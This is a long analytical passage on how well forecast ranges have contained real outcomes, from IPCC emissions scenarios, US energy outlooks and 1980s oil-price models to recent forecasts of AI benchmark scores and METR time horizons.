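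The IPCC's climate assessments have drawn on four generations of emissions scenarios, from 1990, 1992, 2000 and the 2010s. *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions for IPCC reports* (Pedersen, Santos and colleagues, 2021) compared these scenarios with actual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry. Those emissions grew from about 6.2 billion tonnes of carbon in 1990 to about 10 billion in 2018, an average of 1.7% a year.

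| Scenario set | Years compared | Where world emissions fell |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 33 | Just above the highest scenario after 2000 |
| 1992 | 28 | Inside the range, close to the middle |
| 2000 | 20 | Inside the range |
| 2010s, without new climate policy | 15 | Inside the range, near the low end in recent years |

Emissions grew slightly faster than in any scenario in the 1990 set. The set had four scenarios: a baseline, a low-emissions scenario and two in which governments adopt climate policies. The baseline, which was also the highest, had emissions growing by 1.7% a year from 1985 to 2020, and Pedersen and colleagues put the actual figure at 1.8%. The baseline was excellent as a single forecast, but because no scenario was higher, even a slight underestimate put the outcome outside the range. Later teams added high-emissions scenarios.

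Three successes out of four are not a useful measure of coverage, such as 75%, because all four results depend on the same history of world emissions. The newest set is also a weak test because its scenarios start in 2005 but were published in the 2010s, when modellers already knew much of the outcome. Two members of the evaluation team, Detlef van Vuuren and Rob Swart, had helped produce some of the scenarios, though other researchers can repeat the comparison.

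Across the four sets, annual emissions in 2100 range from about 3 to 35 billion tonnes of carbon. But the scenarios in each set start close together and separate slowly, so the comparison so far covers only the early, narrower part of each range. It can't show whether the ranges for 2100 are wide enough.

### Errors that cancelled

The ranges did worse for groups of countries than for the world as a whole. The 1992 and 2000 scenarios projected too little emissions growth in China, India and other countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Actual emissions inside the OECD were at the low end of the 1992 range and below the 2000 range. The two errors partly cancelled, which kept the world total well inside the ranges.

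The scenarios also did poorly on energy from sources other than fossil fuels, which grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2017. The 1992 scenarios ranged from 2.8% to 4.9%, entirely above the actual rate, and the 2000 scenarios ranged from 1.7% to 3.9%, with the actual rate at the very bottom. A set of scenarios can therefore have a range that contains total emissions and still be wrong about how the world produces its energy. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that the good record for world emissions is weak evidence that the ranges will do as well in future.

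### The short life of a best guess

IS92a, the middle scenario of the 1992 set, tracked world emissions well for almost three decades. On its own, it would have been about as good a forecast as the full range. But few people would have trusted it throughout, because emissions grew unevenly. They rose by about 0.6% a year from 1992 to 1998, 2.6% from 1999 to 2012 and 0.8% from 2013 to 2018.

While emissions were growing fast, several researchers argued that the high ends of the ranges were too low. Many climate scientists later treated RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions, as "business as usual", although its designers had placed it near the 90th percentile of the emissions scenarios in the literature. Emissions growth then slowed, and RCP8.5 no longer looked like a good best guess. The favourite single scenario had changed twice in about 25 years, while actual emissions stayed inside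 the 1992 range.

Matthew Burgess and colleagues argued in 2020 that the IPCC's baseline scenarios had been too high. They compared the baselines in its fifth assessment, and the newer ones from the 2010s, with what happened from 2005 to 2017. Emissions were lower than the baselines projected, mainly because income per person grew more slowly than the modellers had assumed. They thought incomes were unlikely to catch up with the baselines before mid-century.

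This is compatible with the finding that the ranges held, because an outcome near the bottom of a range is still within its limits. But most of the scenarios were then too high, and the middle of the range was wrong as a forecast. The comparison also depends on the measure used. Total human emissions of carbon dioxide between 2005 and 2020 were close to the total in RCP8.5, even though annual growth by the end of the period was much slower than in that scenario.

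### Intervals from past errors

The US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Outlook* forecasts American energy prices, production and consumption. It contains a reference case and several alternative scenarios, none of which is given a probability. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the Outlook's past forecast errors are a better guide to its uncertainty than its scenarios are.

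The idea goes back to a 1971 paper by W. H. Williams and M. L. Goodman. In the version that did best, a forecaster takes four steps:

1. Compare the forecasts in past Outlooks with the actual values. For most quantities, the error is the forecast minus the actual value, divided by the actual value. For prices, it is the logarithm of the forecast divided by the actual value, because a price can rise by several hundred percent but can't fall by more than 100%.
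2. Group the errors by how many years ahead the forecast looked.
3. Calculate the standard deviation of the errors in each group.
4. Place a normal distribution with that standard deviation around the newest forecast for the same number of years ahead.

In the study, the standard deviation for forecasts five years ahead was much larger for the oil price (0.577 in logarithms) than for electricity sales (0.044). An 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations to each side of the reference case. If the reference case gave an oil price of $80 in five years, the interval would run from $38 to $168, while the interval for electricity sales would run from 5% below the reference case to 6% above it. Ten years ahead, the oil interval would widen to between $23 and $276, but the electricity interval would stay within about 11% of the reference case.

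Kaack and colleagues also tried three variations. The first uses the past errors directly, without fitting a normal distribution. The second also shifts the errors so that their median is zero. The third replaces forecast errors with past changes in the quantity itself over periods of the same length, which helps when few old forecasts exist.

A fair test needs outcomes that played no part in building the intervals. The researchers used data up to 2002 to build them and then applied them to the Outlooks of 2003 to 2014, leaving out 2009, for 18 quantities. They judged the results with the continuous ranked probability score, which can be written as

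score = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

where y is the outcome, X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecaster's distribution, and E means the average. The first term penalizes probability that lies far from the outcome. The second gives credit for spread, so that forecasters don't gain by pretending to be certain. As with the interval score, a lower result is better, but this score judges the entire distribution instead of two end points.

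Suppose one forecaster is certain that a price will be 100, and another gives equal chances to 80 and 120. If the price is 120, the first forecaster scores 20. The second is wrong by 20 on average but gets a credit of 10, which leaves a score of 10. If the price is 100, the first scores 0 and the second again scores 10.

The normal distribution built from past errors scored significantly better than the Outlook's scenarios for all 18 quantities, and it was the best of the four methods for nine of them. The researchers gave equal probability to the reference case, the highest scenario and the lowest scenario. They also tried a more generous reading that treated the distance from the reference case to the furthest scenario as one standard deviation, so that an outcome has about a one in three chance of falling further away than that. The best method for each quantity still scored significantly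 better than the scenarios, except for petroleum consumption.

The EIA's scenarios did badly because their range was too narrow. For forecasts two to nine years ahead, the actual value fell between the lowest and highest scenarios only 13.7% of the time on average. The EIA designs the scenarios to show how the reference case changes when one assumption changes, such as economic growth or the oil price, and doesn't claim that their range has any particular chance of containing the outcome. Each scenario therefore keeps most of the reference case's other assumptions, and if several of those are wrong together, the outcome can easily fall outside the whole range. The climate scenarios differ in many assumptions at once, which is probably one reason they did better.

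The study also found that correcting the Outlook for its past bias made the central forecast worse for 16 of the 18 quantities. If the EIA had tended to overestimate a quantity, it didn't reliably go on doing so. The size of past errors was more useful than their direction. For ten quantities, assuming that the latest value would never change would have been more accurate than the reference case, partly because American energy use stopped growing in those years.

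The test was small, with at most 11 Outlooks for each forecast length. Errors in neighbouring years are also related. For example, the EIA overestimated coal prices for a long period and then underestimated them for another. The researchers treated the scores as independent when they calculated significance, so the evidence is weaker than the 95% confidence levels suggest. Scoring better than the scenarios doesn't prove that an 80% interval based on past errors will contain 80% of future outcomes. It won't if the energy system or the EIA's skill changes too much.

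### The 1986 oil price

A large collection of models and scenarios can also miss the actual outcome. In 1980 Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum brought together 43 economists and energy experts to study future oil prices. They ran ten leading models under 12 scenarios that varied factors such as economic growth and oil supply. They called one scenario the reference, a "plausible median case", but warned readers not to treat its results as a forecast.

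Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, used the models' results to estimate what oil price a reader might have expected for 1986. Under the reference scenario, the ten models gave an average of about $39 a barrel, with 90% limits of about $27 and $51. The actual price was about $13. If the limits had come from a sound normal distribution, a price that low would have had roughly a one in 5,000 chance, so a flawed interval is a much more likely explanation for the miss than bad luck.

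Draper distinguishes three sources of uncertainty: which scenario would come closest to reality, which model was best for a given scenario, and how far the price would depart from even the best model's prediction. The interval of $27 to $51 reflects only the disagreement between models. One of the other 11 scenarios produced paths fairly close to the actual one, so a reader who had taken all 12 seriously would have been less surprised. But the group's final report concentrated on the reference scenario. Draper cites an estimate that governments and companies invested $500 billion in the early 1980s based on forecasts like these.

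Over a longer period, even the full set of scenarios did not include the actual price. Gately (1986) points out in *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse* that no model had a lower oil price in 2000 than in 1980 under any of the 12 scenarios. The experts concluded that the main uncertainty was how fast prices would rise. After inflation, oil in 2000 cost less than half as much as it had in 1980.

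The ten models came from universities, government, industry and consultants, but they shared important assumptions. In all of them, the oil exporters' group OPEC met whatever demand was left after other countries' production. Saudi Arabia largely played this role between 1979 and 1985, cutting its output by more than 60% to support the price. It and some of its neighbours then decided to win back market share, and the price fell by more than half in the first six months of 1986. Models in which OPEC always meets the remaining demand can hardly represent such a decision.

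Most of the models were already wrong before the collapse. Gately compared them with events up to 1985, using the scenario with low economic growth because it was closest to what happened. Only three of the ten models projected any fall in prices, and each of those projected less than half the actual fall. Nearly all the modellers underestimated how far demand for OPEC's oil would drop, and all but one underestimated production elsewhere. The forum had also given them common assumptions that understated how strongly people cut their oil use when prices rise. Because of these shared assumptions and errors, the ten models provided far less information than ten independent forecasts would have.

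Experts had been wrong in the other direction too. In a 1978 survey, Gately found that almost all analysts expected little change in real oil prices over the next five years, but the price doubled in 1979–80. After that shock, they expected further rises. Between 1981 and 1985, the median published projection for the price in 2000 fell by almost 40%, following the current price down. Their long-range projections depended heavily on recent events, so the span of projections at any one time was a poor guide to how far they might move.

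### Experiments on scenarios and overconfidence

Most people give intervals that are too narrow. The 90% intervals given by the German traders and students, for example, contained the answer about a third of the time or less. Business experience doesn't remove the problem. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey collected forecasts of stock market returns from American finance executives over about a decade. The executives' 80% intervals contained the actual return only 36% of the time.

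Scenarios might help by making people think of outcomes they would otherwise ignore. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker reported experiments in which business students who worked with several scenarios tended to widen their ranges. But scenarios that seemed too extreme could narrow them. A student who finds a story absurd may become more confident that nothing like it will happen.

Wider ranges are an improvement for overconfident people, but an experiment that measures only width can't show whether the ranges contain the actual outcome about as often as they are supposed to. How confident people feel also doesn't always match how wide their ranges are. Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found in 1996 that reading scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts, while reading conflicting scenarios led them to give wider ranges.

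In 2019, Paul Goodwin, Sinan Gönül and Dilek Önkal found that giving people an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario could worsen both their forecasts of product demand and their subsequent decisions about how much to produce. One possible explanation is that the stories in the scenarios draw attention away from the record of past demand, which is often the better evidence.

These experiments give scenario writers limited support. Reading several believable scenarios can make people less certain, which is useful because most people are too certain, but it doesn't guarantee that their intervals will be calibrated. Forecasters can correct intervals more directly by using past errors, which show how much wider the intervals need to be.

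### From emissions to AI

World emissions are unusually easy to capture in a range. Power stations, factories and vehicles last for decades, so emissions can't change very quickly, and errors for one group of countries can offset errors for another. The oil price, by contrast, can halve within months because a few producers change their minds. The EIA's scenarios failed even for slow-moving quantities such as electricity sales, because they left too many assumptions unchanged.

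AI capabilities change much faster than any of these. World emissions grew by about 60% in 28 years. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, the pace in the latest report on METR's measure, grows by 60% in about two and a half months. Errors in the growth rate also matter far more for AI. If emissions grow by 2.6% a year instead of 0.6%, the rates in the fast and slow periods since 1992, they are 22% higher after a decade. If a time horizon doubles every three months instead of every six, it is 16 times as long after two years.

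The good record of emissions ranges is therefore weak evidence that a range for AI will contain the actual outcome. A scenario team can still change many assumptions at once and place scenarios on both sides of its best guess, as the emissions teams did. It can also learn from the oil models to look for a decision that none of its scenarios allows for, since a few companies and governments strongly influence the pace of AI, much as a few exporters influenced the price of oil.

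Intervals based on past forecast errors would be more useful still, but the record for AI is short. Kaack and colleagues had more than 30 years of forecasts, all from one agency and for quantities whose definitions they could keep nearly constant. METR's series begins with models from 2019, so it covers only three separate two-year periods, and METR first published the measure in 2025. A forecaster could instead use the variation that needs no old forecasts and base the interval on past changes in the horizon itself. But the trend has been upward throughout, so this interval would include faster and slower growth and give almost no probability to a halt.

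## The record of AI forecasts and scenario sets so far

Few AI forecasts have both a stated interval and a known outcome, and most of those covered only one to three years. Forecasters in 2021 and 2022 mostly expected too little progress. Those who answered around the start of 2025 came much closer, overestimating progress in some cases and underestimating it in others.

### Benchmark forecasts from 2021

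In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks, standard tests for comparing systems. Between 60 and 70 people on the Hypermind platform gave probability distributions for the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. The table compares their central forecasts for 2022 with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
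|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 (recognizing images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

A calibrated forecaster would miss two or more of four independent 90% intervals about 5% of the time. The forecast for the MATH benchmark was the furthest off. The best score in August 2021 was 6.9%, and the forecasters did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025. Google's Minerva reached 50% three years earlier than they expected.

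Google published Minerva on the day the question closed. If it had published a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and a forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high. The forecasters would still have been badly wrong about the pace of progress, but a count of hits and misses for June 2022 would not have shown that error.

Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, so some of the intervals were narrower than they wanted. This probably doesn't explain the miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, who took part and later co-wrote AI 2027, was 90% sure that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to forecast the 2026 MATH score separately, using any distribution they liked. The score reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile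 of their forecast for 2026.

Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result of 69.6% came at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so an 80% interval would have contained both (Steinhardt 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). Metaculus users did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result fell far outside their distribution. Steinhardt had warned in 2022 that their median MMLU forecast of 72.5% was too low, because he estimated that combining two existing AI systems would already give 74.2%.

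Over the two years, three of the six results fell outside Hypermind's distributions, all on the high side. Steinhardt himself points out that his two good forecasts are too few to show that he is calibrated.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger test in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to four AI results.

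| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The institute's summary gives no intervals for these questions, but the probabilities allow a rough count of how many results such intervals would have contained. If each figure is the probability of a result at least as good, or as early, as the one that happened, a figure below 10% means the result fell outside a conventional 80% interval. On that basis, the experts' intervals would have contained three of the four results and the superforecasters' only one. This treats each group as a single forecaster, though individual members could have done much better or worse.

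The superforecasters' first answers were even worse. According to Steinhardt, their initial 95th percentile for the MATH score in 2024 was 55%, because many of them had not accounted for Minerva. The best score passed 55% by the middle of 2023. The superforecasters raised their forecasts substantially before the tournament ended.

The participants underestimated progress in AI but expected far more progress on climate technology than occurred. The median superforecaster thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert said $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. A forecaster who responded to the AI results by making every technology forecast more optimistic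 would have done worse on these questions.

Across all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which such rules work well. The median of the participants' answers was more accurate than individual answers by about one standard deviation. However, there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and it did not beat trend extrapolation.

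### Intervals for 2025

The most direct evidence on coverage comes from a survey by AI Digest, a publication about AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of 421 people, who forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025 and could add an 80% interval to each numerical forecast. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

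| Quantity | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
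| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Respondents gave 906 valid intervals, and about 77% contained the outcome. This is very close to 80% and far better than the finance executives' 36%.

These coverage figures call for some caution. Only 35% to 39% of the people who answered each question gave a valid interval, and they may have been the more careful ones. The published figures don't include the widths of the intervals, so it is unclear how informative the intervals were. Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, and the coverage figure for that question may still use the lower result. A major update in July also replaced or altered most of the OSWorld tasks, so respondents were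 forecasting scores on a test that did not yet fully exist.

Results also differed widely between questions, which the overall figure doesn't show. On revenue, 42% of the intervals missed, about twice as many as should have. Part of the error came from the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The actual total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and the three companies' combined revenue grew 4.8-fold, so those forecasts would have been too low even with the correct starting figure.

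A median forecast can be almost exactly right even when many individual intervals miss the result. On FrontierMath, the median was within one percentage point of the result, but nearly a quarter of the intervals missed it. The median was less accurate on SWE-bench Verified, where it was seven percentage points too high, yet only 13% of the intervals missed. Judging the intervals by the accuracy of the medians would therefore rank these two questions in the wrong order.

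Forecasters can also overcorrect, as they did on FrontierMath. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a reported score of about 24%, far above the previous record of 2%. The median forecast made before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median forecast made afterwards was around 10% above it.

Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. They gave 40% for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, so that forecast could not be scored.

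Forecasters' short-term accuracy has so far been little help in judging who is right about the longer term. Respondents who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100.

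### Medians without intervals for 2026

Some forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute's current panel already look too low. In late 2025, the institute asked members to predict the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

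The apparent error of five years comes from a test with only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The previous best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so luck could explain a good part of the gap. The question also counts the highest score on any set of problems during the period, which makes a high result more likely when each set is small.

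Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. When the survey began, the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's median and was less than half an hour below the other two, with more than seven months left in the year. Some panellists may have answered after seeing this result, which may have raised their forecasts.

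The Forecasting Research Institute did not publish other quantiles with these medians, so the forecasts cannot be tested for coverage. For an expert with a median of 3.4 hours, an outcome of 8 hours would be far outside an 80% interval ending at 4 hours but well within one ending at 12.

An 80% horizon near eight hours is possible. METR put the 50% horizon of Mythos at 16 hours or more, at least five times its 80% horizon. If that ratio also applies to the 50% horizon of about one working week reported in November, the corresponding 80% horizon is at most about eight hours. The median expert gave an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. But METR had added much longer tasks by November, so the panel's forecasts and the newer measurement don't refer to quite the same quantity.

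The institute did report quartiles for one question. The median expert gave a 25% chance that top AI companies would be worth $13 million or less per employee in 2026, and a 25% chance that they would be worth $21 million or more. Readers can check this 50% interval once the year's figures are available.

### An interval that its author soon abandoned

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and her 60% interval ran from about 15 hours (20th percentile) to about 40 hours (80th percentile).

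By early March Cotra thought the interval was much too low, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. METR's 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra also looked at the individual tasks. Of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

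Cotra gave most weight to the trend since 2019, which implied about 16 hours. The trend since 2024 implied 43 hours, and the trend in 2025 alone implied 54. Her 80th percentile was therefore lower than a simple extension of 2025's growth, though she knew growth might have sped up.

The November estimate of about 40 hours (one working week) is almost exactly at the upper end of the interval she had abandoned, and well below her revised guess. It doesn't show whether either forecast was right, because the figure is rounded and comes from press reports, and METR's new tasks are more open-ended than the ones she had in mind. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the older tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solved most of them, so METR could no longer properly measure the quantity she had forecast by the time the answer was due.

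Qualitative forecasts are not necessarily easier to score. Cotra also predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she writes that she decided in the summer that this prediction was clearly wrong, but then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 did not give intervals for its story, so the AI Futures Project graded the story's speed instead. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each numerical prediction a score that compares actual progress with predicted progress. A score of 1 means events kept pace with the story, and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. The project concluded that progress in 2025 was at about 65% of the story's pace, and later revised this to "more like 75%".

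The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The mean of all 15 is 75% and the median is 84%. The preferred method averages within each category first, so that computing power doesn't dominate, and gives between 58% and 66%.

AI 2027 predicted progress that was too fast in some areas and too slow in others. It predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the score reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October instead of June, but its annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI 2027 also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, now estimates that the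 lead is two months at most.

Some of the scores reflect changes in the baseline as well as events. The lowest score was for how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the graders explained in a discussion at Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was at 104% of the pace in a central run of the authors' original model, but at 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error, so critics and supporters could each cite the comparison that suits them.

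Most of the story's descriptions of 2025 were also accurate by its authors' own assessment, though they admit that some were easy because they were already true when it was published. An independent grader might have been less generous.

A pace below 100% is no evidence against the authors' wider beliefs. One of them had considered the story faster than about 80% of possible futures, so he expected a somewhat slower year. At 65% of the story's pace, however, the move from fully automated programming to superintelligence, which the story places in 2027, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, and allowing for this moves the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

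People at the AI Futures Project also took part in the AI Digest survey. According to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413, and two colleagues came 10th and 16th. They did better than most on Cybench, where progress was faster than the typical respondent expected, and on public concern, which grew more slowly than the typical respondent expected. They did worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they expected too much progress.

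Another well-known single forecast is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its main predictions. Three were on track, two were open, two were too early to judge, and one, that openly available models would fade in importance, was clearly wrong. Only that last prediction had a definite result, because a prediction that is on track can still fail.

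### Scenario sets for 2030

The official scenario sets describe 2030, so nobody yet knows whether their ranges will contain the outcome. But AI could pass the level described in a low-end scenario before then.

In May 2026, METR estimated Mythos's time horizon at 16 hours or more, at least four times the four hours in the OECD's stall scenario. If two days means 16 working hours, that estimate also matched the slowdown scenario's projection for 2030. The one-week time horizon reported in November exceeds both scenarios' figures.

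These comparisons are inexact because the time horizon comes mainly from software tasks, while the OECD's classes also cover abilities such as social skills and robotics. A system can complete a 16-hour programming task half the time and still be a poor match for the slowdown scenario's assistant, which has to be useful across many kinds of work. The estimate for Mythos was also at the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

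A halt in progress also remains possible. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, the best systems of 2030 would resemble those of 2026. The OECD's description, in which they resemble those of 2025, would be right about the stall but would understate capabilities. Planners can still use the scenario to test what happens when progress stops if they raise its starting point. The four-hour figure is no longer suitable as the lower end of a forecast range, at least for software.

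The UK government's scenario sets show a similar change. In AI Disappoints, the least advanced of the five scenarios that officials wrote in 2023, the leading systems of 2030 have only begun to move beyond generative AI and narrow tools for specific problems. Systems that can independently complete programming tasks lasting several hours seem to have passed that level by 2026. The scenario's other main element, that firms struggle to make good use of AI, could still come true.

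The officials raised the bottom of the range in the 2026 update, where the lowest capability score is above the level of 2026 systems. It is harder to tell how much they changed the other scenarios, because the first set placed capability between two extremes and the second uses a five-point scale.

Raising the bottom does not mean the 2023 range failed. Four of its five scenarios had more capable AI than the lowest one, and the outcome in 2030 may well fall among those four. Any forecaster should discard low values as AI passes them, just as someone forecasting a year's total rainfall raises their minimum after a wet spring.

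### Which way the forecasts missed

Thirteen of the AI test results above can be compared with a central forecast: four from Hypermind in 2022, four from the tournament and five from the AI Digest survey. The result was higher than the forecast in 11 of them, though by less than a point on FrontierMath. The errors also became smaller. The 2022 MATH result was four times the forecast, while none of the five results in 2025 was more than about a third above its forecast.

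The two exceptions were image recognition under adversarial attack in 2022 and SWE-bench Verified in 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, AI 2027's prediction and the survey's median were both too high, so a range between them would have missed the actual score.

The 13 results are also far from independent. MATH and MMLU each appear twice, and one new model can raise the best score on several benchmarks at once. Even if the outcomes were fully independent, it would take about 16 of them for 60% coverage to be two standard deviations below the 80% expected of a calibrated forecaster, and 64 for 70% coverage. The AI Digest survey had only seven outcomes with intervals.

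## Parameter and structural uncertainty in models of AI progress

Too few AI forecasts have resolved for forecasters to base the width of an interval on past errors, so many calculate intervals from a model of AI progress. An interval from a single model usually covers parameter uncertainty but not structural uncertainty. Forecasts from different models can differ by several times the width of any one model's interval.

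### Three doubling times from one series

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates how fast the 50% time horizon of the best AI systems has been doubling. METR fitted exponential trends from three different starting years.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | Not given |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 107 to 161 days |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | Not given |

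The interval for the middle fit excludes both of the other estimates. All three can be right about the past, because growth may have sped up. They conflict only when a forecaster has to choose which rate will continue.

METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap. It draws random samples from its task families, tasks and attempts, refits the trend to each sample, and reports the spread of the results. The interval of 107 to 161 days therefore shows how much the estimate might change with another set of similar tasks. It doesn't cover the choice of starting year or the possibility that growth isn't exponential.

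The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the interval reflects. On its previous task suite, METR estimated a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days, with an interval of 129 to 211 days. The new suite's estimate of 131 days is just inside that interval. The two suites share many tasks, so their estimates should be closer than those from two independent suites. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

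A projection shows how much the choice of fit matters. If the horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every T days, then after t days it is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/T)

Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. The table projects it 668 days ahead, to December 2027.

| Assumption | Number of doublings | Projected horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 0 | 12 hours |
| Fit since 2019 | 3.4 | 127 hours |
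| Fit since 2023, slow end of interval | 4.1 | 213 hours |
| Fit since 2023 | 5.1 | 414 hours |
| Fit since 2023, fast end of interval | 6.2 | 909 hours |
| Fit since 2024 | 7.5 | About 2,230 hours |

The top of the middle fit's range is about four times the bottom. Across the three fits, the highest projection is nearly 18 times the lowest, and all three assume that exponential growth continues.

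These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. METR calculated the doubling times before March 2026, when it removed a penalty that had mistakenly made the fitted success curves too shallow, but the 12-hour figure comes from after the correction. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The first two doubling times have barely changed since then. Poleg, a website author who charts METR's results, reports that METR's later fits to 26 models give doubling times of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. The plateau in the table is already out of date, since METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours in May. The doubling time reported in November, 3.6 months (about 110 days), falls within the middle fit's interval, though METR had changed its tasks again by then.

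### Combining the fits

A forecaster who doesn't want to choose one fit can mix them, in the same way as the experts' forecasts earlier. If M stands for a model and y for the outcome, the combined distribution is

p(y) = Σ p(M) p(y | M)

where p(M) is the weight on each model and p(y | M) is the forecast that the model gives. As with the experts, the variance of the mixture is the average variance within the models plus the variance between their central forecasts. This is the law of total variance:

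Var(y) = Σ p(M) Var(y | M) + Σ p(M) (E[y | M] − E[y])²

This is easiest to apply to the number of doublings. The three fits give 3.40, 5.11 and 7.54 doublings, and with equal weights the variance between them is 2.89. The middle fit's interval runs from 4.15 to 6.24 doublings. If it is a 95% interval, as METR's usually are, the standard deviation is about 0.53 and the variance is 0.29. METR gives no intervals for the other two fits, so the simplest assumption is that they have the same spread. The variance between the fits then makes up 2.89 of the total 3.17, or about 91%.

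The middle fit alone gives an 80% interval of about 257 to 665 hours. The mixture gives about 104 to 2,710 hours, which is close to the invented forecaster's interval in the opening example.

This calculation treats the starting horizon of 12 hours as exact, but METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Including that uncertainty adds roughly 0.86 to the variance within each fit, which lowers the share of the variance that lies between fits to about 72%. This figure is also approximate, because METR estimated the trend and the starting point from mostly the same tasks, so their errors are related.

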